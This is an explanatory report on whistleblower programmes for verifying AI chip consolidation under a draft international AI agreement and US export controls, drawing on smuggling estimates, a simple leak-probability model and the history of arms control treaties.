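# Whistleblower protection and reporting channels for AI chip monitoring

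## What is chip consolidation, and who would know if it were evaded?

AI chips are specialised processors that data centers use to train and run AI models. Researchers usually compare them in "H100-equivalents", units of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. Chip consolidation means finding AI chips, declaring them to an international body and gathering them into facilities that inspectors can monitor. A large data center could stay where it is, as long as its owner accepts the monitoring.

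No treaty requires this today. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2025, sets out, article by article, a draft agreement that would. Scher and colleagues belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation. No government backs the draft, and they write that the political will for it does not exist.

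The US does have export controls, which are laws that forbid selling listed goods to certain countries or users, or require a license to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, applies them to AI chips.

Both the treaty and the export controls could fail if somebody keeps or moves chips without the authorities knowing. Somebody else will usually have installed, shipped or paid for those chips. Here, an insider is anyone who learns of a violation through their work, whether as an employee, contractor, supplier or official. A whistleblower is an insider who reports the violation to someone able to act on it.

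### Why the proposal aims at chips

The MIRI draft would halt work towards artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt would last until developers could proceed safely, possibly for decades. The draft measures training runs by their total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers could not start a run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about four times the upper limit.

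Frontier training currently takes thousands of AI chips, which cost roughly $30,000 each in 2025 and come from a concentrated supply chain. Inspectors enforcing a limit on training computation therefore have something physical to count. The limit would be impossible to enforce if any computer could do the training in reasonable time. Counting chips could become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the smallest cluster worth monitoring would shrink at the same rate, which is one reason the draft restricts some AI research as well as hardware.

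Scher and colleagues argue that regulators should track existing chips as well as new ones, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if fast-growing production makes them a small share of the world total. They don't trust voluntary declarations, because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Remote monitoring might one day remove the need to gather chips together, but they expect the necessary security features to take another two to five years to develop, and until then inspectors will need physical access to the chips.

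An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. A Coalition Technical Body (CTB) would coordinate the monitoring and receive reports.

### What Article V would require

Article V of the draft, on consolidation, applies to any "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of connected AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as connected if they sit in the same place, if their host machines exchange data at more than 25 gigabits per second, or if someone has networked them to work on the same job. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify, as would a single Nvidia GB200 NVL72 server.

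Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individual would cross the threshold by accident. The threshold also fits the training limits. Running at half their theoretical speed, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could therefore reach the supervised range in about a week, but would find it impractical to reach the prohibited range.

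Scher and colleagues think that data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. The draft therefore covers clusters far smaller than they are confident of detecting, and they mention that the threshold might have to fall further, to eight.

Each state would have 120 days from the agreement taking effect to locate every covered cluster in its jurisdiction, bring it into a declared facility and give the CTB a register. The register would list the chips' location, type and quantity, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. States would update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors would need physical access, and the draft suggests they should be able to reach any cluster from an international airport within 12 hours.

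After that, a state would have to give the CTB at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of chips, at home or abroad, and wait for its approval. Inspectors could watch the transfer. A broken or surplus chip would count as a working one until it had been destroyed under supervision and the CTB had arranged certification of its destruction. Article VI extends the tracking to factories, from the fabrication of processors and memory through testing, packaging and assembly. Any plant that monitors could not track would have to stop making AI chips.

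Sets of chips below the threshold could stay outside the declared facilities, as long as nobody combined them into a larger cluster or rotated them between sites to defeat monitoring. States would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales. Scher and colleagues accept that a private citizen might still build a covered cluster from chips outside those facilities, and they list whistleblower protection among the measures that would help expose it.

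Under paragraph 4, "Whistleblower protections and incentives under Article X apply to the consolidation process". The paragraph also has the CTB maintain protected reporting channels, which keep a report secure and the reporter's identity confidential or unknown. Article X also contains the rules for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site.

Companies would still own their chips, but the owner of a small cluster might have to send it to a larger data center and use it over a network, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues don't consider this especially onerous. A company that keeps its machines in-house for secrecy might disagree, and some owners would presumably be tempted not to declare their chips.

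A government that hides its own chips is a harder problem than a company that does. Article V has each state carry out its own consolidation while the others observe, and Scher and colleagues concede that this may not give enough assurance if a state deliberately undermines the process. They also consider a staged version in which states would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 within the following 30 days. Staging would give inspectors time to build capacity, but it would also give a cheating state more time to hide its smaller clusters.

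### The export controls already in force

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. It aims to keep the best chips away from particular countries and companies, a much narrower task than accounting for every cluster in the world.

Policy towards China has shifted several times since. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200. One condition in the Federal Register caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain off limits, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure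 mounts*.

Even the permitted trade has since stalled. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data center products to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, then told investors on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Beijing has also imposed limits. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to Reuters reporting cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

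The latest change is an interim final rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026. It took effect three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Sellers already needed licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to companies anywhere with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other restricted countries. The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion (the movement of controlled goods to a prohibited place or user). It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader Biden administration scheme that BIS had never enforced. These changes, described in Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), have exceptions, notably for companies with US headquarters that meet reporting requirements.

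The rule also covers rented computing power. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies from China and the other restricted countries. That is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It is about 47 times the threshold in the MIRI draft. Data centers that already provide such access have 90 days to obtain a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can also fall under the rule if their use changes. Customs officers have nothing to inspect in that case, so the likely witnesses are the data center's own sales, legal and operations staff.

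These controls apply to a sale, a shipment or a use. They do not require chips to be gathered at monitored sites. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that proposals to have the Commerce Department track AI chips were still only bills in the Senate in November 2026. Another bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would pay people who report violations.

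### How many chips have slipped through

The only real record of how AI chips go missing comes from export controls. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. H100-equivalents measure computing power, and the corresponding number of physical chips is lower, about 466,000.

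Epoch AI reached the figure in two ways. For the export side, it collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which together allege the diversion or disappearance of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up around nine-tenths of that total. In one, US prosecutors have charged employees of the server maker Supermicro over the diversion of $2.5 billion in Nvidia hardware, though they explicitly claim only that $510 million worth reached China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 across Megaspeed's sites. No court has established where the difference went.

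To estimate a total from alleged cases, Epoch AI discounted for false claims and for shipments that never arrived, then scaled up for undetected smuggling. Its median assumption is that a quarter of smuggled computing power is detected, within a range of 10% to 80%. This is a guess by analogy, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and Epoch AI treats it as the largest source of uncertainty on the export side. The resulting median was about 530,000.

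Epoch AI's second estimate started from the market inside China. It multiplied the estimated number of dealers by the volume each might handle, then added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. That gave about 700,000, with an even wider range. The two estimates overlap a good deal, which is mildly reassuring, although they draw on some of the same reported cases. Later trade data point the same way. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this gap as consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

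I would put more weight on the lower half of the range than on the exact median.

The public allegations already reach nearly 300,000, and any higher estimate depends on assumptions about undetected smuggling. If the assumed detection rate is roughly right, most of the smuggled hardware passed through people's hands without leading to a public case. Some of those people broke no local law, because selling these chips is legal inside China. A dealer's employee there who reported a sale to BIS would be reporting a breach of another country's rules.

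### Who would notice

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) ask which employees would know about which violations. They note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people, and count whistleblower programmes among six largely independent ways to check compliance. Such programmes need no new technology, unlike the methods that rely on security features in chips or on sensors attached to them.

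Their list of witnesses directly covers undeclared computing power, and the first row of the table below follows that list. They do not separately treat registers, transfers, destruction records or chip production, so the witnesses in those rows are inferred from the work that Articles V and VI of the MIRI draft would require.

| Violation | Who would be placed to notice | What they might know |
| --- | --- | --- |
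| Undeclared cluster | Data center builders, technicians, maintenance and security staff; suppliers of chips, energy and equipment; finance, procurement and legal staff; AI researchers who use the cluster; officials who order or coordinate it | That a working AI facility exists, where it is and roughly how large it is |
| Chips left off a register | Technicians who install and service the chips; finance and procurement staff; officials who compile the register | That the hardware on site, or the hardware paid for, exceeds the declared quantity |
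| Diversion in transit | Logistics and customs staff; the supplier's shipping and sales employees; technicians at the intended destination | That a shipment's contents or destination do not match its papers |
| False destruction record | Technicians and contractors who handle retired hardware; officials who witness or certify the destruction | That chips listed as destroyed still exist |
| Unrecorded production | Employees at fabrication, memory, testing, packaging and assembly plants; suppliers of materials; finance staff | That output or deliveries exceed the recorded figures |

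Supplier employees appear in several rows because their work takes them inside other companies' buildings. Epoch AI quotes press reporting in which a broker described a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. According to the broker, the order was so large that Nvidia staff had to visit to check that the equipment was properly installed.

Most of these people would know only a small part of what was happening. A technician who installs forty servers would not know whether the CTB's register lists forty or twenty. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors let employees check the declarations that bear on their own work, so that someone unaware of any violation could still point out a false number. They doubt this would always be enough. A determined state could divide the work so that few people saw much of it, and choose those few for their loyalty.

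The number of possible witnesses also depends on the size of the operation. Baker and colleagues have in mind operations that use thousands of chips for months and need builders, electricians and accountants. The MIRI draft's threshold is much lower, at 16 H100-equivalents. Three servers in an existing building need no construction crew and perhaps no procurement department, so there are fewer possible witnesses at the same sizes where Scher and colleagues expect other detection methods to struggle.

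## How much could insiders reveal that inspections and surveillance would miss?

Surveillance from outside relies mostly on detecting electricity use and heat. One H100 draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city. Scher and colleagues point out that such a site needs large transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images. But sixteen H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts, so the building that houses them could look ordinary.

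*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) tries to find the size at which each way of enforcing an AI agreement stops working. It estimates that satellites reliably find facilities above a limit of about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. The MIRI draft requires states to declare clusters about 600 times smaller than that limit.

Records reveal more than satellite images, but they are better at showing who owns chips than where they are housed. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, but had identified the facilities housing only 15% of the total. Epoch AI was looking only for large facilities and relying on public sources, so a government with access to sales records would do better. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between hundreds of thousands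 and millions of chips have no known owner. They suggest that whistleblowers might help close this gap, but add that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

If inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this first search to fail before other parts of enforcement as the threshold falls. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that restrictions on AI research would be harder to verify than those on past weapons programmes, because data centers and chips are the only input to the research with a notable physical footprint, and relatively few chips are needed.

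A state could try to hide a large data center by building it underground, pumping its waste heat into a large body of water, or placing it in a power plant to mask its electricity use (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024). All of these methods require builders, and some require specialists. Few companies have experience with underwater data centers, for example, and Baker and colleagues note that hiring one would expose the project to potential whistleblowers at that company. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers underwater sites that could support training on 100,000 H100-equivalents. It finds that the best chance of detection comes during deployment, from watching the few firms that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables.

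Hiding a large site from satellites tends to increase the number of people who know about it, though this isn't true of a small cluster in an ordinary building.

### What the MIRI draft expects of whistleblowers

In Appendix D of the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues rate eleven ways of finding chips at different cluster sizes, once for a state searching its own territory and once for other countries checking on that state. The table gives some of their ratings for the international check, along with the time a cluster would need to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP. "Very" means very useful, "somewhat" means useful but not to be relied on, and a dash means no rating.

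| H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.1 | 1.2 | 12 | 117 | 731 |
| Target for registering clusters | Day 1 | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 100 | Year 2 |
| Satellite and aerial surveillance | Very | Very | Somewhat | – | – |
| Power monitoring | Very | Very | – | – | – |
| Inspections | Very | Very | Very | Very | Somewhat |
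| Interviews and human intelligence | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Black market monitoring | – | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Whistleblower programmes | Very | Very | Very | Very | Very |

At 16 H100-equivalents, only four methods still get the top rating: black market monitoring and whistleblower programmes, which are in the table, and mandatory reporting and supply chain tracking, which are not. Inspections remain useful for larger clusters, but inspectors need a reason to visit a particular building, and a whistleblower could give them its address.

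For a state searching its own territory, Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers only "somewhat" useful at every size. That makes sense, since a government can demand sales records from distributors, question technicians and send in the police. Foreign inspectors have much less power to do this, so whistleblowers could give them information they could not otherwise get.

Whistleblowers may be less useful for exposing a project with 16 chips than one with 100,000. Scher and colleagues are optimistic about whistleblowers for two reasons. They expect states to sign such an agreement only if concern about AI is already widespread, in which case some insiders would probably share it. They also expect even a carefully compartmentalised state project to involve many people. The first reason applies to projects of any size, but the second may not, because a project with three servers might involve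 only a handful of people.

The timetable in Appendix D also shows how quickly a report would have to arrive. Inspectors would have roughly as long to find a cluster as it would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about 12 days for 1,000 chips and two years for 16. Article V gives states 120 days for all covered clusters, so the search for the smallest ones seems to be expected to run well past the formal deadline.

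### Why whistleblowing counts as a separate layer

Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification are security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In their scheme, a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. They rank satellite images and inspections for undeclared clusters lower, as supplements, because a violator could clearly get around these even if inspectors used them well.

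Baker and colleagues rank whistleblowers above satellites because they judge a method by whether they can think of a plausible answer to each way of evading it. A satellite can't see a data center under a mountain, and its operator can do little about that. If an employer intimidates its staff or blocks their messages, the verifier can respond with anonymity, private meetings or asylum. These responses may not work, however, and Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes "unclear".

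The layers are largely independent because they fail for different reasons. A technician can still talk if a chip has a security flaw, and a power meter gives the same reading however loyal the technician is. Whistleblowers can also protect the technical layers, because tampering requires people who could report it. An interviewee with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at a company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because the change needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail.

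The three layers that rely on people (whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence) are less independent of one another. If a state picks a small group of loyal employees and watches them closely, it weakens whistleblowing and interviews at the same time, and probably human intelligence as well. Multiplying their individual chances of failure would therefore understate the chance that all three fail.

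A stronger argument for whistleblower programmes is that they could be ready quickly. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate them as highly feasible and estimate that they would take less than a year to develop, because governments have used them before and they need no new technology. By comparison, the paper estimates one to four years for AI systems that could review a country's sensitive data and output only a non-sensitive result.

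This rating is about how soon a programme could start, so it is weak evidence of how many violations the programme would catch. Scher and Thiergart's programme also includes asylum guarantees and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, and a year seems optimistic for setting up those channels. Aaron Scher co-wrote both this paper and the MIRI draft, so their similar conclusions about whistleblowers shouldn't count as two independent opinions.

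Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than hunt for secret data centers, partly because developers are getting better at spreading a training run across several sites. Data centers with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together do the work of a large one. A shipping clerk who knows where the chips went might then be more useful than a technician who has seen only one of the sites.

### How likely is it that somebody reports?

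According to Baker and colleagues, the success of a whistleblower programme depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. A simple model shows how these combine. Suppose that n people know about a violation, and that each has the same probability p of reporting it within a year, independently of the others. One person stays silent with probability 1 − p, and all of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one report is therefore

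1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The values of p below are purely illustrative. An n of 300 is reasonable for a large AI project. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many potential witnesses, such as the people who built and maintained the data centers.

| Chance that one person reports in a year | 30 insiders | 300 insiders |
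| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% |

Thirty insiders who each have a 1% chance of talking create about the same chance that someone talks as 300 insiders who each have a 0.1% chance. So a state gains about as much by involving a tenth as many people as by making each person ten times less likely to talk. Wasil and colleagues list secrecy measures and a smaller organisation as the two ways to evade whistleblowers.

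The chance of a report also grows with time. If each of 300 insiders has a 0.1% chance of reporting per year, the probability of at least one report rises from 26% in one year to 78% over five. But 1,000 H100s can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in only 12 days, and the chance that any of the 300 reports in that time is about 1%. Witnesses would normally have longer, because someone has to hide and install the chips before the run starts. Even so, whistleblowers seem much more likely to expose a hidden stock of chips that lasts for years than to stop a quick training run.

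The weakest part of the model is its assumption that insiders decide independently whether to report. The same employer vets them all and the same security service watches them, so if one is too frightened to report, the others probably are too. Suppose that in nine operations out of ten the state controls insiders so tightly that nobody would report, and that in the tenth each person has a 1% chance of reporting. The average chance per person is still 0.1%, but with 300 insiders the probability of a report falls from 26% to under 10%. Adding insiders can't raise it above 10%, whereas the independent model gives 95% for 3,000 insiders.

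Compartmentalisation reduces the number of people who could report a violation. If 270 of the 300 believe that the authorities have registered their site, only the other 30 know about the violation, so n is 30. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees check the declarations that concern their own work. The best argument for this is that it could turn some of the 270 into witnesses.

The formula also counts any report as a success, even one that nobody believes or that is too vague to act on. If only half of all reports were good enough to justify an inspection, the 26% figure would drop to 14%.

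Real leak rates would help, but they are hard to find. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) built a similar model and estimated its parameters from known scandals. It used the model to test popular conspiracy theories, such as claims about the moon landings, by estimating how long so many people could have kept a secret. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which applies the approach again, assumes that each conspirator has a tiny, constant chance of exposing the secret in each unit of time, whether deliberately or by accident, and that leaks are independent.

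There are reasons not to apply a leak rate from this work to hidden AI chips. A sample of known scandals leaves out all the secrets that were kept, which probably makes people look more likely to leak than they are. The weakness already noted in assuming that leaks are independent also matters more for a closely watched military site than for an ordinary organisation.

The formula in the COVID-19 paper also gives oddly low results when leaks are likely. It uses the probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where N is the number of conspirators and p is each one's chance of leaking, as a continuous rate of exposure. If p is an annual figure, this rate can never exceed one exposure per year, so the chance that a secret comes out in its first year is at most 63%, even with a million conspirators. For 300 people with a 1% chance each, the formula gives 61% where the simple model gives 95%. The gap is small when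 p is small. At 0.1%, the two figures are 23% and 26%.

Koopmanschap and Barten give the size at which detection of covert data centers becomes unreliable, which is useful but isn't a probability of detection. Epoch AI's assumed 25% detection rate for smuggling is a poor substitute because it covers every method of detection and describes smugglers who want to make money, many of whom have to find customers. A government hiding chips in a military facility would have fewer reasons to talk to strangers.

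### What exposed the known diversion cases

There is only thin evidence that insiders helped expose the large diversion cases of recent years. We would expect them to have helped if they are such a good source of information.

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart to analyse them, found a chip made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC inside an AI processor from Huawei, the Chinese technology company under US export restrictions. People at whichever company ordered the chips presumably knew their destination, but the matter became public only through laboratory analysis of the hardware.

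The Megaspeed case rests on the gap between the company's imports and Nvidia's count of its processors. Records like these can show that chips are missing but not where they went, which a driver or a warehouse manager might know.

The origin of the Supermicro case is less clear. BIS put a hold on the company's shipments to the buyer long before the 2026 indictment made the allegations public, and the Financial Times reported in 2025 that Supermicro products were popular on China's black market. Epoch AI's account does not identify what prompted the hold, which may have been a tip from an employee or a routine check.

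The indictment suggests that potential witnesses existed. Prosecutors allege that the buyer could not have stored or used the huge number of servers it ordered, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. Anyone who worked in the buyer's warehouse would have been well placed to notice. But the people charged were themselves Supermicro employees, and some of the insiders who know most about a diversion will be the ones running it.

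None of the three cases is a clear example of an insider exposing a major diversion. But three cases are too few to settle the matter, and an insider's part in a case may never become public because investigators and journalists usually protect their sources.

People who sell restricted chips do talk to reporters. Epoch AI describes a 2024 investigation in which Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors of the chips and spoke to 25 of them. New York Times reporters found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11 vendors. These people had little reason to hide, because the sales are legal in China and sellers need customers. Epoch AI thinks most smuggled chips pass through intermediaries like these, with a median estimate of 82%, but that journalists find it much harder to learn about schemes that stay inside a single organisation. A hidden government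 cluster would be such a scheme, so the dealers' openness is a poor guide to whether its staff would talk.

Epoch AI argues that detecting smuggling eventually is easier than intercepting a particular shipment, because catching a repeat offender once can reveal all the earlier deals. A bookkeeper who blows the whistle after three years could expose three years of shipments. That would help a treaty body trying to account for every chip, even if it came too late to stop the shipments.

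### Fewer witnesses as AI automates the work

All of this assumes that large AI projects will keep needing many people, which Baker and colleagues acknowledge may not be true. AI systems are taking over more software engineering and AI research, and a state that could replace most of its researchers with AI would have fewer people to vet and watch. If a project shrank from 300 insiders to 50, the chance of a report within a year would fall from 26% to 5% at p = 0.1%, and from 95% to 39% at p = 1%.

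They reply that some people would still be involved even if AI could do all the engineering. Someone would have to lead the organisation and build and maintain the data center, and people may also oversee how the AI systems are used. The research on underwater data centers partly supports the point about maintenance. It identifies the large amount of hands-on work that training runs currently require as the main obstacle to putting a data center underwater. If operators could already run a large cluster without technicians, hiding one underwater would be much more practical.

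This reply works better for chip consolidation than for rules about how developers train their models. A maintenance worker probably can't tell whether a training run has exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, and the researchers who could tell are the people automation might replace. But an undeclared cluster is itself a violation. An electrician who works on one knows that it exists and where it is, and would only need to learn that it isn't on the register to recognize the violation.

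Baker and colleagues also suggest that an agreement could require developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and try to report them. A state could remove this behaviour or leave it out of training, but it would need people to do this, and they could report it.

The reply is weakest for small clusters. A cluster of a hundred thousand chips will need a maintenance crew as long as hardware breaks, but one trusted technician could probably maintain three servers. Automation could also replace the researchers who used those servers, leaving the technician and whoever gave the orders as the only insiders.

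## Do arms control agreements protect people who report violations?

None of the major arms control treaties protects a person who reports a violation. Some let inspectors question staff, and several have detailed rules for protecting the secrets that inspectors learn. But none forbids a government from dismissing or imprisoning a technician for giving inspectors information. Scientists and lawyers have proposed such a rule since the 1950s, but states have never adopted it.

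### What the treaties contain

Scher and colleagues claim that nothing in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), or in the safeguards built on it, would protect informants from retaliation by their government. Only the country's own laws could do that. The texts support this claim. All eleven articles of the NPT address states. Article III requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, which means monitoring and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but it gives no rights to the people who work in nuclear plants.

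The detailed rules come from INFCIRC/153, *The Structure and Content of Agreements*, the IAEA's template for its agreement with each country. Paragraph 5 requires the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information. This could presumably include an informant's name, in which case the IAEA should not reveal it. But the paragraph binds only the agency, and nothing in the agreement would stop a state's security service from arresting an informant it had identified on its own.

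In 1997 the IAEA approved a model Additional Protocol, under which states report more of their nuclear activities and give inspectors wider access. According to an IAEA brochure, the agency should be able to give assurance about undeclared as well as declared material and activities. Insiders could help most with what is undeclared, but the protocol has no clause about insiders either.

Governments pass intelligence to the IAEA. Scher and colleagues mention satellite images and documents about Iran's undeclared enrichment, and intelligence that led the agency to demand a special inspection in North Korea. An insider's information could reach the agency this way, but the insider would first have to give it to a foreign intelligence service, and most countries punish that as espionage.

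The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* explicitly gives inspectors the right to interview anyone who works at a site, but only with representatives of the inspected state in the room. The state can object that a question is irrelevant. If the head of the inspection team disagrees, the team sends the state the question in writing, and the state replies. Inspectors can record any refusal in their report.

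Inspectors have much better protection. They and their papers have diplomatic inviolability, and they can use codes to contact headquarters. If a worker slipped an inspector a note, the state could not lawfully seize it from the inspector, but the Convention would not stop the state from punishing the worker.

These interviews are a poor substitute for voluntary reports. The inspectors must already be at the right site and ask the right question, and the employee must answer in front of an official. A voluntary report can identify a site that nobody suspected, and the employer need not find out. The Convention's rules for *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons* also let inspectors interview victims, eyewitnesses and medical staff. This helps establish whether an attack took place, but again the rules do not guarantee the safety of the people interviewed.

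The Convention has an *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* but no similar annex for people who provide information. The annex covers handling confidential data, the conduct of the secretariat's staff, protecting sensitive installations during inspections and the procedure after a breach. It has the same legal force as the Convention's main articles, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*.

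The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites and inspectors to verify the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles, and START I, which limited long-range ones. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means, such as satellites. For thirteen years, the INF Treaty allowed inspectors to monitor the gates of designated former missile factories, where they could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and x-ray some of them. Under START I, the two sides shared almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights. Neither treaty offered anything to an engineer who knew about a hidden factory. The negotiators may have felt little need for informants because missiles and their launchers are large, but they would have needed informants more to find something as small as sixteen computer chips.

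### A duty to report, from 1946 to 1961

The idea that citizens should help monitor their own governments is almost as old as nuclear weapons. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a workshop at Princeton University, traces it to a 1946 essay by the physicist Leo Szilard. Lewis Bohn developed it in a 1956 memorandum for the RAND Corporation. In 1958, Seymour Melman edited *Inspection for Disarmament*, a study of inspection methods that included a chapter by W. M. Evan called "Inspection by the People".

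Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn turned the idea into treaty language in *World Peace Through World Law*, their plan for a revised United Nations Charter. The physicist Joseph Rotblat quotes their text in a later chapter (Rotblat (1993), in *Societal Verification*). Clark and Sohn's two short paragraphs cover most of what later proposals contain. Anyone with information about a violation would have to report it immediately to a UN Inspection Service. The General Assembly would make rules for rewarding informants and giving asylum to them and their families. No nation could penalise informants, "directly, or indirectly".

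Bohn put more weight on domestic law. In a 1961 chapter, he proposed that every government joining an arms control agreement make it a crime to violate the agreement or to hide a violation from the international agency. Governments would also have to publicise these laws, and failing to do so would be a major violation. Inspectors could easily check whether a government was telling its citizens about their duty, even before anyone had reported a violation. Bohn also approved of financial and other rewards.

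In *The Voice of the Dolphins*, a satirical story from the same year, Szilard suggested that the government accused of a violation pay the informant one million dollars, tax-free. The informant would have to return the money if the information turned out to be invalid. The scheme would need an independent body to decide which reports were valid, because the accused government would have the most to hide and a strong incentive to dispute every report.

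These plans depended on "general and complete disarmament", which the UN debated intensely in the early 1960s. According to Rotblat, interest faded once it became clear that such a radical change was politically unrealistic, as the Cold War intensified and the UN lost standing. The Princeton workshop report gives two further reasons: the United States worried about spying, and governments secretly developed surveillance planes and satellites that could monitor large nuclear facilities without help from citizens. The second reason applies less to small clusters of AI chips.

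In 1958 the American Institute of Public Opinion and its affiliates polled people in six countries about reporting secret attempts to make nuclear weapons. According to Rotblat's summary, large majorities favoured making it a duty to report such attempts, and at least half the people in each country said they would report one themselves. Across the whole survey, 84% of scientists and engineers said they would report, compared with 69% of other people.

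These numbers probably overstate how many insiders would report. If each of ten insiders had an independent 50% chance of reporting, the chance that all ten would stay silent would be about one in a thousand. Yet Iraq carried on undeclared nuclear work for years before inspectors discovered it after the 1991 Gulf War. The comparison is imperfect because Iraqis had no legal duty to report and no protected channel, while all six countries in the poll were democracies. Still, hardly any respondents would have had a secret to reveal or a job to lose by revealing it, and only about 1.5% were scientists or engineers.

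### Rotblat's case and the objections to it

Rotblat had worked on the Manhattan Project and co-founded Pugwash, a movement of scientists against nuclear weapons. He revived the idea after the Cold War and called it "societal verification". He thought that technical methods could verify the reduction of nuclear arsenals to a few per cent of their existing size, but not their complete elimination. He argued that a verification system that is 90 to 95% effective is generally acceptable for other weapons, but that a state that hid even a few nuclear weapons in a disarmed world could blackmail everyone else.

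Rotblat wanted the treaty to make reporting both a right and a civic duty, and to require every member state to write this into national law. Giving information to the international authority would then no longer be treason, because citizens would be obeying their own country's law.

Rotblat also wanted scientists and engineers to set up watchdog organisations. These would keep a register of people with relevant skills and notice when someone changed jobs or stopped publishing. They would also look for projects that recruited more young scientists than their stated purpose required, or bought unusual amounts of equipment. He thought members could do this without appearing to spy on their colleagues, but it's hard to see how a register of people's movements would avoid that impression.

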